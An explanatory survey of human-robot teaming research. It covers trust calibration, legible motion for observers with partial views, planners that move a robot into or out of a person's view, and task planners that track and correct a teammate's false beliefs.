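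Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for only as much trust as the task needs. If trust exceeds the robot's abilities, the robot or a teammate can reduce it by warning about the robot's limits. If the task demands more trust than the robot deserves, a person can take over some of the decisions. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would hand back control. In the office, the robot could plan its own route when carrying a parcel of paper clips but need approval to carry anything beside an open cup. Webb and Hunt have not yet tested the full scheme. They also count closer monitoring as a sign of lost trust that could prompt the robot to repair it, but the robot should let a supervisor keep watching if they have good reason to.

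Trust can also conflict with getting the job done. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive a simulated car while a robot car repeatedly tried to merge in front of them. Each person met three versions of the robot car, 20 times each. When it was predictable and polite, people learned to keep it out, but their median trust rating was 5 out of 7. When it was unpredictable, they gave way more often and rated it 2. When it switched between the two styles, they gave way as often as they did to the unpredictable version and rated it 3. The drivers took part in every encounter, so they based their trust on behaviour they had seen.

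The delivery robot's supervisor can prevent unearned trust from putting parcels at risk by watching deliveries at the minimum rate from the supervision game, however much they trust the robot. Watching a random third of deliveries costs them about 2.7 per delivery on average, compared with 14.9 if they watch less as their trust rises.

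## Timing legible motion for people who see only part of it

The most legible plan on the grid made both of its sideways moves at the start, because the usual score gives early steps the most weight. That plan can be one of the least legible for someone who arrives late.

### Early looks and late looks

On the grid, the robot moves from (0,0) to its goal at (2,4). The other possible goal is (−2,4). Suppose an observer sees only the last two moves and does not know where the robot started. They can still apply the formula for guessing the goal if they treat the first position they see as the start and both goals as equally likely at that point.

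If the robot went right first, this observer sees it go up from (2,2) to (2,4). A robot heading for the other goal also has to go up two squares and could do so here without a longer route, so the probability of the true goal stays at 0.50 until the robot stops. If the robot went up first, the observer sees it go right from (0,4) to (2,4). Those two moves would add 4 to the cost of reaching the other goal, so the probability of the true goal is 0.98. The results are reversed for an observer who sees only the first two moves.

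A third plan goes right once, up four times and right once more. The table shows the probability of the true goal after the two moves that each observer sees.

| Plan | Sees moves 1–2 | Sees moves 3–4 | Sees moves 5–6 | Average of early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice, then up | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Up four times, then right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Right, up four times, right | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

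Splitting the two moves to the right between the early and late looks works because the first one an observer sees raises their probability by 0.38 and the second adds only 0.10. Going right first has a higher average than splitting only if the chance of an early look is above 79%, and going up first only if it is below 21%. An observer who sees only the middle two moves learns nothing from any of the three plans. The robot could inform that observer by going right on its second and fourth moves, but a late observer would then be left at 0.50, because two moves to the right can cover only two of the three separate looks.

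Late observers have difficulty largely because they don't know where the robot started. An employee who knows that it always starts from its charging point can tell, when it is at (2,2), that it has already moved two squares to the right, and is 98% sure of the goal. For that employee, going right first is at least as clear as the other plans, no matter when they look. Showing people where the robot starts may therefore help them more than rearranging its route.

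The result also depends on the grid. If the observer thinks the robot could drive diagonally, they would expect a robot heading for the other goal to turn towards it at (2,2). Seeing the robot go straight up from there would then raise their probability for the true goal to 0.82. Going right first and splitting the signal would both average about 0.83, although going up first would still be the clearest plan for a late observer.

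Late signals can also suit people who watch throughout. In *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, Taylor (2024) had 32 people watch a mobile robot travel between six goals, with and without another task to distract them. On routes that began with an area where the robot could not easily show its destination, people were confident of the goal for longer if the robot made its legible movements later, whether or not they were distracted. In data from an earlier study with 300 people, Taylor found that later moments influenced people's understanding more than earlier ones even when the route had no such area.

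These findings are evidence against always giving the first steps the most weight. But people have less time to act on a late signal. For example, a colleague deciding whether to walk to reception for the parcel needs to know early that the robot is already on its way there.

### Awkward angles and blocked views

Even someone who watches a robot's motion from the start may, from their angle, see little of the movement that shows its goal. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016), Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa consider a robot arm that reaches for one of two bottles. Swinging the arm out to the right makes the goal clear to someone sitting opposite, but someone sitting beside the robot can barely see the swing because it is mostly towards or away from them.

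Their method projects the robot's path onto the flat picture that the observer sees, and calculates the cost in that picture:

C̄(ξ) = C(T(ξ)).

Here ξ is the path, T is the projection, and C is a cost that favours smooth movement straight to the goal. The rest of the legibility calculation stays the same. Seen from the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the picture, so a robot reaching for it raises its arm instead of swinging it out. The two movements have the same actual cost, but the raised arm is less clear to an observer who can see the full scene.

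They also model an observer whose view an obstacle blocks for part of the path. While the robot is hidden, the observer estimates how far it has got from the time that has passed. The probability of a goal G is then

P(G | path seen) ∝ exp(V_G(S)) · Σₓ pₜ(x) · exp(−V_G(x)) · P(G),

where V_G(x) is the lowest cost of reaching G from x, S is the start, and pₜ(x) is the probability that the robot is at the hidden position x at time t. (The original has an integral in place of the sum.) The observer can become surer of the goal while seeing nothing, because they assume the robot is making progress. Once it reappears, the route it took behind the obstacle makes no difference to the observer's guess.

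Exaggerated movement behind the obstacle therefore adds nothing to the legibility score. The planner sends the robot roughly straight through the hidden stretch so it can exaggerate more where the observer can see the robot. In the office, the delivery robot would drive straight while it is behind a row of cabinets and make its wide turn before or after them.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both models online. In the first study, 94 people watched a dot cross a region hidden except for a small window. The new planner sent the dot through the window, while the standard legible path missed it. The video stopped after 6, 12 and 18 seconds of a 22-second path, and each time people guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The path through the window scored higher overall (p = 0.010), mainly because of the answers at 12 seconds. By 18 seconds the dot was back in view and the answers for the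 two paths were nearly the same, as the model predicts.

The second study showed 196 people the dot from the side, with nothing in the way. The path planned for that viewpoint scored higher (p = 0.040), but both paths scored worse towards the end. Several people thought the dot was changing goals when it came down to the object. In the third study, which used a simulated robot arm and two viewpoints, people named the right goal 20% of the time with the standard legible movement and 44% with the adapted one. Guessing between the two objects would give 50%, so the standard movement misled most people, and even with the adapted one they did slightly worse than chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot may also need to move its head and torso.

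### Which way the observer is facing

A robot that crosses a large room may spend most of its journey outside a seated person's field of view. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, study a robot waiter whose customers want to know whether it is coming to their table. They assume that a customer can see 60° to either side of the direction they face. The visibility of a point q is

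V(q) = max(1 − θ / 60°, 0),

where θ is the angle between that direction and the point. A robot straight ahead has a visibility of 1, a robot 30° to one side has 0.5, and a robot beyond 60° has 0.

The score for a path of T steps, written as a sum, is

legibility = (1/T) · Σₜ P(G* | start, qₜ) · V(qₜ),

where G* is the true goal and qₜ is the robot's position at step t. Early steps get no extra weight, and unseen steps contribute nothing. The customer's guess again needs only the start and the present position, so this observer is like the employee who knows where the charging point is.

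In an online study, 300 people each watched 60 videos of a simulated restaurant. The videos showed the view from five seats at one table, each facing a different way. As the robot moved, people used a slider to report how sure they were that it was heading for their table or for another one. For each seat, Taylor and colleagues compared a path planned for that seat with a standard legible path. They measured people's average confidence in the correct table and how long before the robot arrived people settled on the right answer and kept to it.

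Customers in the seat with the worst view could see the robot 25% of the time on the standard path to their own table and 43% of the time on the adapted path. People in the two seats with the poorest views did better on both measures with the adapted paths. People in the middle seat also benefited when the robot was coming to their table. Those in the seats with better views did not benefit in the same way.

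At one of these better seats, more time in view did not make the robot's goal clearer. The customer could see the standard path to their table 41% of the time and the adapted path all of the time. But they could see the start of the standard path, where the standard score concentrates its signals. The new score also rewards the robot for being near the centre of the customer's view, which can lead it away from a route that would distinguish the two tables.

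Some adapted paths also made people lose confidence midway. In one seat, people became unsure again an average of 0.81 times per video, compared with 0.38 for the standard path. These paths turned sharply, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that the turn made the robot look as if it would go past the table. Asked how they judged the goal, 158 people mentioned the robot's direction of movement, 92 its eyes or where it was looking, and 63 its distance from the tables. The formula uses only distance, so it can rate a robot as clear when the robot is close to the right table but pointing away from it.

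### Leaving unseen stretches out of the cost

Legibot, a planner for service robots, judges direction instead. Its designers, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, expressly drop the assumption that the observer continuously sees and understands the robot's whole path. The planner works out a short stretch of movement at a time and minimises

C = C_task + λ_sim · C_sim + λ_fov · C_fov.

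C_task covers ordinary matters such as distance to the goal, obstacles and smoothness, and the two λs are weights. To calculate C_sim, the planner first predicts how an ordinary robot would move towards each possible goal. It then adds up the similarity between its own path and the predicted paths to the wrong goals, and subtracts the similarity to the predicted path to the right one. The similarity to the path for a goal G is

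sim = Σₜ v(qₜ) · h(qₜ) · cos φₜ,

where φₜ is the angle between the robot's direction at step t and the predicted direction for G. The cosine is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. The factor h gives more weight to places that are far from the true goal and close to another. The factor v is 1 inside the observer's field of view and 0 outside it, so a movement that nobody can see has no effect on C_sim.

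This comparison uses the robot's current position and direction but not its starting point, so it suits someone who starts watching late. When the robot moves up from (2,2) on the grid, its direction exactly matches the straight line to the true goal. The cosine of the angle between its direction and the line to the other goal is 0.45.

The last term draws the robot into view:

C_fov = Σₜ tanh(θₜ / 60°),

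where θₜ is again the angle from the direction the observer faces. The cost per step is 0 straight ahead, 0.76 at the edge of the field of view and almost 1 directly behind the observer. Moving from the edge to the centre therefore saves 0.76 per step, while coming from behind to the edge saves only 0.23. The formula does more to centre a robot that the observer can already see than to bring a hidden one into view.

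Amirian and colleagues ran the planner on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in their laboratory. The system uses a camera to estimate where people are and which way the intended recipient's head points, so the robot can replan when that person turns. In a user study, they showed 132 people videos of a simulated restaurant from a customer's position. Each video was split into three clips that together covered the first three quarters of the robot's path. After each clip, people said whether the robot was moving towards them or towards someone else, or that they were not sure.

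The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, giving the first clip the most weight. The confidence interval for this score was 0.75 to 0.85 for Legibot and 0.5 to 0.6 for a planner that used C_task alone. People answered correctly more often with Legibot in the first two clips, but not in the third (p = 0.53).

The comparison planner lacked both extra terms, so the whole improvement could have come from avoiding the predicted paths to the wrong goals, and the study does not show that leaving out unseen stretches helped. Participants also watched every clip, so the study did not test what happens when people look away. Amirian and colleagues warn that the planner can make the robot zigzag to avoid resembling the wrong paths, and they leave open how to set the two weights.

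### Several people with different views

A path that is clear from one seat may not be clear from another. When the restaurant robot was heading for the other table, people often understood it less well if its path had been planned for a different seat. Of two neighbours who sat equally far to the left and right of the intended observer, the one on the right consistently did better, probably because they could see more of the area the robot came from. A planner for several observers therefore needs to account for what each can see of the room, as well as where they sit.

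A planner serving several people also needs a rule for combining their interests. Taylor and colleagues point out that adding up everyone's scores can neglect the people with poor views, while concentrating on the worst view can make the path less clear to everyone else. On the grid, suppose four people see only the first two moves and a fifth sees only the last two. Going right first gives an average probability of 0.886, and splitting the signal gives 0.881. A planner that maximises the average would go right first, which raises the first four people from 0.88 to 0.98 but leaves the fifth guessing. A planner that maximises the lowest probability would split the signal.

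*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* presents a planner that gives each observer o a region they can see and a weight M_o. At each step it calculates

Σₒ M_o · L_o / (number of observers who can see the robot now),

where L_o is the legibility of the part of the path that observer o has seen so far. Early steps still count most, but only among those in that observer's region. The planner starts with a straight line to the goal and adjusts it repeatedly to improve this value.

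In one test, a single observer could see only part of an area with three possible goals. The path with the highest standard legibility score curved away from the wrong goals and never entered the observer's region, so it scored 0.333 in this test, the same as a guess among three goals. A straight line scored 0.440 because it happened to cross the region. The new planner's path scored 0.452, a small gain because the robot had to move towards the wrong goals to stay in view.

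The same mathematics can make motion unclear to chosen observers by giving them negative weights. Every test with two observers gave one of them a negative weight, so no test covered two people who both want to know the goal. The tests were simulations with no human participants, and they treated the observers' regions as known and fixed, although people turn and move. The optimiser also shares a weakness with the planner from 2013, in that its paths become more extreme the longer it runs.

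### Wrong views, unseen detours and mixed signals

All these planners depend on an estimate of what the person can see, and a wrong estimate can be worse than none. If the robot on the grid goes up first because it expects the person to look late, but they look early, their probability is 0.50 when it could have been 0.98. Splitting the signal limits the loss to 0.10 in either case, which makes it sensible when the robot knows little about when people look. Some views allow no comparable compromise, as when a raised arm suits the person beside the robot but a sideways swing suits the person opposite.

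A person's field of view is also a poor guide to their attention. The restaurant planners treat anything within 60° of the direction a person faces as at least partly visible, even if the person is reading a menu. If people don't notice the robot, as most passers-by on the Sydney campus did not, a detour into their view is as useless as exaggerated movement behind a wall.

A designer can weight the value of a signal, such as an unexpected step, by the chance that someone sees it. Suppose a detour lowers a plan's score by 2 points but, if seen, raises an observer's probability for the true goal from 0.50 to 0.88, and the designer values a rise from 0 to 1 at 10 points. Being seen adds 3.8 points, so the detour improves the expected score only if the chance that the observer is looking is above 53%. The benefit can be small even when the planner knows this chance exactly. Lepers and colleagues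 tested a maze where the chance of noticing the robot was set to one half. The longer, more visible path improved the total score by only about 7% over the lowest-cost path, from −3.26 to −3.02.

Observers may also need to know different things. In the hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, people needed to know which side the robot would pass on, not its destination. Both needs can arise in one corridor. If the delivery robot moves to the right to show the supervisor at the far end that it is going to the kitchen, a colleague walking towards it may take this as a sign of where it will pass. The robot could show its passing side until the colleague has gone by and then show its destination, provided the supervisor is still looking.

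A robot could also signal where it is going without changing its route. Taylor and colleagues asked participants how they would make their path clear if they were the server, and 156 mentioned eye contact or gaze. A robot with a head could look towards its destination throughout the journey, which would give the same information to people who look early or late, as long as they can see its face.

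## Moving into or out of view during shared work

The observers in the last section wanted to know where the robot was going. A teammate also needs to know what it has already done, but their own work often keeps them from seeing this. For example, someone chopping onions is facing the chopping board and doesn't see the robot behind them wash the last plate or take the meat they were about to fetch. When they finish, they choose their next job based on outdated information about the kitchen.

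### Planning with the teammate's knowledge

*Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) introduces a planner for this problem and a cooking game, Steakhouse, to test it. In the game, a person and a robot cook steak, chop onions, wash plates and serve the dishes. The person sees only a 120° cone in front of them.

The planner's state includes the kitchen, the robot, the person and what the person knows about the kitchen. That knowledge changes according to fixed rules. The person registers an object only after it stays in their view for three time steps. After it leaves their view, they believe it is still where they last saw it until they look there and find it gone. If the robot carries an onion through the person's view, it must therefore take three steps rather than two for the person to know it has the onion and be able to do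 something else.

The robot sees everything and works out the person's knowledge from these rules. It can't observe which job the person has chosen, so it gives each job a probability, based on which way they are heading and what they know. It then takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · [R(s) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′)],

where b(s) is the probability of state s, R(s) is its reward, γ discounts the future, T is the probability of reaching state s′ after starting with a, and V(s′) estimates how well the work will go from there. Each step the robot takes has a cost, and finished work earns a reward, such as 10 for a washed plate and 100 for a served steak. The reward does not mention being seen. Entering the person's view pays only if what they learn leads them to a more useful job.

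The planner can't search every combination of kitchen state and human knowledge in real time because there are too many. For each action, it tries random continuations a few steps long and keeps those that give the person new knowledge. It estimates the rest of the work with a simpler model in which the person's view is unlimited. The planner therefore accounts for the benefit of informing the person now, but not the benefit of avoiding gaps in their knowledge later.

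The resulting robot sometimes takes a longer path or waits. In one kitchen, it walked beside the person for three steps to show them an onion before putting it on the chopping board. In another, it waited to collect a plate until the person had gone past to the grill, so that they would see it take the plate. In a virtual-reality version, it carried a finished dish the long way round a kitchen island to stay in view.

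In simulations of six kitchens, with ten runs in each, teams needed an average of 152.1 actions with this planner and 165.1 with one that assumed the person saw everything. The robot's detours thus reduced the total number of actions by about 8%. However, the simulated person chose jobs by the planner's own rules, which real people may not follow.

### One kitchen where it helped and one where it did not

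Twenty-seven people then worked with both robots in two kitchens. The screen blacked out everything outside their view. They chose jobs from a list, and the program moved them along the shortest path. They could interrupt a job, for example if they picked up meat and then found the grill occupied.

In a kitchen shaped like an upside-down U, people interrupted their jobs less often when working with the robot that accounted for their view (p = 0.012). The gap between their knowledge and the real state of the kitchen was also smaller (p = 0.015). In the kitchen with an island, neither measure differed significantly between the robots (p = 0.636 and 0.823). Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the layout, since people served dishes at a counter on the island and could see all the objects from there.

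The interruptions are better evidence than the knowledge gap because they show what people did. Hsu and colleagues calculated the knowledge gap by comparing the actual state of the kitchen with what their model estimated the person knew, so it partly measures whether the planner did what it was designed to do.

Participants sometimes found the robot's actions confusing or inefficient, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to approximations in the planner. Detours made for the person's benefit may add to the confusion. A robot that stands still until someone walks past can look broken to a person who doesn't know why it is waiting.

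The designers chose the 120° cone and the three-step delay. In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out that planners of this kind typically depend on a hand-written rule for how a person's knowledge changes. Such a rule cannot fit both a cook who keeps glancing around and one who is absorbed in a recipe.

### Inferring the field of view from actions

Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, have the robot estimate the person's field of view instead. They describe it by the angle θ of a cone that turns with the person. The robot starts with a probability for each possible angle and updates it after every action the person takes:

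bₜ(θ) ∝ P(aₜ | history, θ) · bₜ₋₁(θ).

Here bₜ(θ) is the probability of angle θ after step t, and P(aₜ | history, θ) is how likely a person with that field of view would be to take action aₜ. Fu and colleagues get this likelihood from a set of decision rules that model how people choose actions.

Suppose a colleague in the office is sorting post at a table, and the delivery robot has left their parcel on a shelf 45° to the left of the way they face. A 120° cone takes in the shelf and a 60° cone does not. The robot thinks the two equally likely at first. It expects a colleague who has seen the parcel to walk to reception for it only 20% of the time, and one who hasn't to do so 90% of the time. The colleague walks to reception. The probability of the wide view falls to

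0.5 · 0.2 / (0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.9) = 0.18.

A second walk like this would lower it to 0.05.

The result depends on knowing what the colleague wants. If they often go to reception for stamps, and would walk there 80% of the time even after seeing the parcel, the first walk lowers the probability of the wide view only to 0.47. Fu and colleagues found that inferring the view and inferring the task are closely linked, and that a robot that considers only one of them can attribute an action to the wrong cause.

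Their method also assumes that the person's angle of view stays the same throughout an interaction. After ten wasted walks to reception, the robot in the example would be almost certain that the colleague had a narrow view. If the colleague then became more alert, each new action might be eight times as likely from someone with a wide view as from someone with a narrow one. Even then, the robot would need eight such actions before it thought the wide view more likely. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that attention shifts with focus and task, and suggest tracking a changing view as a next step.

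A narrow view can also look like inattention. In *Understanding and Imitating Human-Robot Motion with Restricted Visual Fields*, Bhatt, Zhen and colleagues (2024) separate the two by modelling a moving agent with a viewing angle, a viewing range and a probability of noticing an obstacle in view. From 500 simulated paths, they estimated this probability as 0.44 when the true value was 0.4, and as 0.83 when it was 0.8. They estimated each parameter with the others known, which is easier than telling whether a person has a narrow view or is distracted.

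A robot can also work out what people have seen by watching their bodies. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a robot follows a simulated person through a house where someone has moved most of the objects. It estimates the person's view from the direction of their hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to read across a room, and guesses the path they took while out of its sight. It estimated where the person believed the objects were with an average error of about 0.36 metres. This method needs no theory of how the person chooses jobs, and it works before they have made any mistakes that reveal what they believe. But it assumes that people notice everything in view. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing this assumption with a level of confidence that the person noticed an object, based on its angle or how long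 it was visible.

### Adjusting the robot's actions

Fu and colleagues add the estimated view to an existing planner, called the base policy, as a filter on its choices. For each candidate action a, the filter simulates the next H steps and calculates the share of them in which the robot would be visible to someone with field of view θ:

C(a, θ) = (1/H) · Σₖ P(robot visible at step k | a, θ).

It averages this share over the possible views, C̄(a) = Σ_θ bₜ(θ) · C(a, θ), and the robot takes the action with the lowest

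−log π(a) + λ · C̄(a),

where π(a) is the probability the base policy gives to the action. A positive λ keeps the robot out of view, a negative λ brings it into view, and λ = 0 leaves the base policy unchanged.

Suppose that in the office, the base policy gives the direct route a probability of 0.7 and a route past the front of the colleague's table 0.3. On the direct route, the colleague could see the robot for 60% of the next steps with a wide view and never with a narrow one. On the route past the table, the colleague could see it for 80% of the next steps with a wide view and 60% with a narrow one. The designer wants the robot to be seen, so they set λ = −2.

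| Probability of the wide view | Score of the direct route | Score of the route past the table | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.24 | −0.20 | Direct |
| 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.07 | Past the table |

The colleague's wasted walk to reception therefore changes the robot's route on the next delivery.

Three limits protect the robot's own task. The filter never chooses an action that the base policy rules out, so a constraint against carrying a parcel next to open coffee still holds if it is part of that policy. The filter also rejects actions that would take much longer than the base policy's choice, and it changes nothing while the robot is too unsure of the person's view. In the cooking game, the filter chose among the base policy's three highest-ranked jobs and took 91 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for the game to run in real time.

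### Twelve people cooking and driving

Fu and colleagues tested both directions with 12 people. In the cooking game, walls divided the kitchen so that the person and the robot had to pass each other ingredients. In the driving game, the person drove along a crowded motorway for 60 seconds while the robot policies controlled the other cars. Half saw a 30° cone and half a 60° cone. Each person played each game once with each of the three versions (unfiltered, out-of-view and in-view), in varying order, without being told which was which.

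| Result | Unfiltered | Out of view | In view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: jobs completed per person | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11.75 |
| Cooking: dishes delivered by all 12 people | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Driving: collisions per session | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Driving: average distance | 1,779 m | 1,855 m | 1,733 m |

In cooking, the difference between the in-view and unfiltered robots was large and statistically significant (p < 0.001). Ten people ranked the in-view robot best, and the other two preferred the out-of-view one. One participant noticed that the in-view robot passed food across the counter as if to show what it was carrying.

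The game's interface favoured the in-view robot. The menu let people look for an item only after they had seen the robot carry it, so a participant who only suspected that the robot had taken the meat could not go and look for it. In a real kitchen they could turn round, walk over or ask, and being seen would probably help less.

Visibility also cannot explain the whole improvement, because people did better with the robot that avoided their view than with the unfiltered one. The simulations showed the same pattern. With the study's base policy, teams delivered an average of 0.69 dishes with the unfiltered robot, 0.91 with the robot that stayed out of view and 1.06 with the one that stayed in view. That policy assumes the person can see everything, so it may make poor choices that almost any adjustment would improve. With two simpler base policies, staying out of view slightly reduced the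 number of dishes. Comparing the two filtered robots, 11.75 jobs against 5.67, is therefore a better way to judge the effect of moving into or out of view than comparing them with the unfiltered robot's 3.17.

Simulated people with the narrowest field of view, 30°, depended most on seeing the robot. With the study's base policy, they delivered 0.50 dishes with the in-view robot and 0.12 with the out-of-view one, compared with 1.10 and 1.05 for those with a 60° view.

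The driving differences are much smaller. With 12 sessions per condition, the averages correspond to 15 collisions with unfiltered traffic, 14 when cars stayed out of view and 17 when they moved into it. The simulations give more support for staying out of view. With one type of traffic, it reduced collisions from 4.03 to 2.62 per session. With the other type, it helped drivers who had a 60° or 90° view. It did not help those with a 30° view, who mostly hit cars they never saw. In the study, people rated the out-of-view cars as more helpful than the unfiltered ones (p = 0.036), and seven of the 12 ranked them best.

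Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit to cars ahead speeding up to leave the driver's view, which spread out the traffic and cleared the road. But a car can also leave a driver's view by staying in their blind spot, and the filter's visibility score does not distinguish between the two. *Tips for Driving Safely Around Large Trucks or Buses*, from the US road-safety agency FMCSA, tells drivers to slow down or move ahead to stay visible. In Britain, Safe Driving for Life's *Blind spots and how to deal with them* (2021) advises drivers to spend no longer than necessary in another driver's blind spot. The driving results therefore support giving people room, but they are a poor reason to hide from people at close range.

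### When to be seen

The two games differ in what the person could do with what they saw. In the kitchen, people who saw the robot with the meat learned where the meat was and what to do next. On the motorway, another car in view was mostly something to avoid. The filter cannot determine whether a sighting would be useful, because the designer fixes the sign of λ in advance. Hsu and colleagues' planner accounts for whether new knowledge would change the person's next job, but it does not penalize distracting them.

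A designer could combine the two ideas and send the robot into view when

p · (q · W − k) > x.

Here p is the chance that the person notices the robot, q is the chance that they lack the information and would act on it, W is the effort the information would save them, k is the penalty for distracting them, and x is the added penalty for the robot's route. Suppose the colleague is about to walk to reception for a parcel the robot has already collected. If the walk would waste 10 units of effort, the penalties are 1 unit for a distraction and 2 for the detour, and the colleague notices the robot 90% of the time, the detour is worthwhile when q is above 32%. If the colleague has already seen the robot take the parcel, q is zero, and the robot should stay out of view if the added penalty for doing so is less than 0.9 units.

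A supervisor who must watch the robot to be able to stop it has less control when the robot stays out of view to avoid distracting them. The designer should not use a positive λ in that case, even if the supervisor finds the robot less distracting.

A robot that stays out of view can also be distracting. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* reports that people may stop working to look for a robot arm they cannot see. Its planner penalises the angle between the person's predicted gaze and the robot's hand, and reduces the penalty when the person's future head position is uncertain. *Navigation in the Presence of Humans* (Sisbot, Alami and colleagues, 2005) had already proposed a planner that kept a robot in view for people's comfort. It gave a larger penalty to places where a person would have to turn their head than to those where they only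 had to move their eyes. It also steered the robot away from passing close behind obstacles, where it might appear suddenly and startle someone.

A more visible approach is not always more comfortable, though. Sisbot and colleagues also describe a trial in which a robot brought a television remote control to people in an armchair. Eighty percent liked an approach from the front least, and most preferred the robot to come from the right. The researchers had expected people to prefer the front, where they could see the robot throughout. Some people had stretched out their legs in front of them, which may partly explain the result.

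The robot could also say that it has the parcel, which works even if the colleague is facing away. But speech takes time to understand and can interrupt at a bad moment. *Timing the Message* (2025) describes a system that learns when to speak and what to say, allows for the time people need to understand and react, and can cut a message short if the situation changes.

A robot has to explain some things even to a person who is watching it. A colleague who sees the robot with the parcel learns where the parcel is, but not whether it is waterproof. Hiranaka and colleagues built a system that infers from people's actions which part of a task they have misunderstood, then corrects the misunderstanding. In a study with 20 people, it corrected 90% of the misconceptions. The delivery robot needs to estimate what its colleague has missed before it can choose between taking a detour, sending a message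 and doing nothing.

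## Planning around what the person missed

When a colleague comes back from lunch, the delivery robot can infer little from their field of view about what they believe happened in the past hour. Their beliefs depend on which events they were there for and which results they can still see. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, have built planners that track both. The planners produce the whole plan before the task begins, so the robot can prepare for foreseeable absences, such as a teammate leaving to fetch something.

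They extend HATP/EHDA, a planner that Guilhem Buisan and colleagues published in 2022 for a robot that shares a task with a person it cannot command. The plan branches wherever the person could do more than one thing, and includes a robot response for each branch. But HATP/EHDA assumed that everyone knows about every action as soon as it happens.

### Facts a person can see later

Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning*, give the example of a man sitting at a table with a cup of coffee some distance away. While he isn't paying attention, the robot adds sugar and pushes the cup towards him. When he looks again, he can see the cup has moved, but he could only know about the sugar if he had seen the robot add it. They call the cup's position observable and the sugar inferable, and the designer labels every fact as one or the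 other.

In the office example, a supervisor who comes back to their desk can see that the coffee and the parcel have arrived, but not whether both came on the same tray.

For each fact x, the planner stores its true value, R(x), and the value the person believes, H(x). Beliefs change when the person acts, witnesses an action, looks around or receives a message. After each action by the robot, the planner makes two updates in order:

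- if the action changed x and the person witnessed it, H(x) takes the new value;
- if x is observable and the person is in the place where x can be seen, H(x) takes the value R(x).

H(x) stays the same when a person is not a witness, so an absent person keeps believing whatever they believed when they left. A witness is anyone in the same place as the robot, and a place is an area the designer defines, such as a kitchen.

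This rule doesn't fit the man at the table. He and the robot are in the same place, so the planner would assume he knew about the sugar. A designer could handle this by treating inattention as a separate place. The later planner in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) counts two agents as present together only if they are at the same table and both focused on it. The robot then has to know where the person's attention is, which is much harder to predict than which room they are in.

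### Deciding whether to speak or wait

A false belief may do no harm. *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) shows how its planner checks whether one does, using the example of a person and a robot who cook pasta together. The robot has to turn on the stove, and the person has to fetch the pasta from the next room and pour it in. Either can salt the water. The robot also has to clean the counter, which doesn't concern the person.

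Suppose the person leaves without adding salt, and the robot turns on the stove and salts the water while they are away. The person now has two false beliefs. When they return, they see that the stove is on, which corrects one belief, but they still think the water is unsalted.

The planner predicts what the person might do next given their beliefs, and what they might do if they knew the truth. It treats a false belief as relevant if the two sets of actions differ, or if the same action would have different effects. Here the belief is relevant because the person would add salt or ask about it, whereas someone who knew the truth would pour in the pasta. If the person had instead missed the robot cleaning the counter, their next action would be the same either way, so the robot would say nothing.

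To decide what to say, the planner lists every fact the person has wrong. It tries correcting one fact, then two, and so on until no relevant false belief remains. Each correction counts the same, so this search finds the shortest sufficient message. The planner schedules the message for when the robot and the person are together again, before the person acts on the mistake.

The robot may also be able to avoid the false belief. The planner traces the belief back to the action that caused it and creates another branch, in which the robot postpones that action until the person can see it. In the kitchen, the robot turns on the stove at once but waits to add the salt until the person returns. The planner tries this only if the problem is caused by a single inferable fact that the person wasn't already wrong about at the start.

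Whether a false belief is relevant depends on the designer's model of the person's job. If the office supervisor's only remaining task in the model is to sign for the parcel, they will sign whether or not it shared a tray with open coffee, so the planner treats their false belief about the tray as harmless. If the model also includes checking a parcel for damp after a shared trip, the same belief is relevant. A designer who leaves out this check therefore unintentionally stops the robot from telling the supervisor about the tray.

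Favier and colleagues acknowledge that the test also treats any change in the person's next action as a reason to step in, whether the change would help or hurt. Bolander and Grosinger, in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, look at outcomes instead. In their example, a woman called Hanna thinks that a dispenser full of salt contains sugar, and that the blue car behind her house is red. Her robot should tell her about the salt if she is about to use the dispenser for her coffee. If she skips coffee, the correction might seem meddlesome, and the colour of the car may never matter. The warning is also useless once she has tasted the coffee, because she then knows about the salt.

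The comparison from the previous section also applies to messages. If the robot has left a colleague's parcel in one of two closed lockers, it should tell them which one when the message is likely to save them more effort than listening to it takes.

### How often the planners succeed

Favier and colleagues compared the 2023 planner with HATP/EHDA on 512 problems in each of three simulated settings, in which a person and a robot cooked, packed boxes with balls, or serviced a car. The problems differed in which facts were true at the start and which of those facts the person was wrong about.

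| Setting | HATP/EHDA finds a working plan | New planner finds a working plan | New plans with a message | New plans with a message, if the robot can also delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking pasta | 18.6% | 100% | 69.5% | 65.2% |
| Packing boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Servicing a car | 12.5% | 100% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| Average | 18.7% | 100% | 72.6% | 68.1% |

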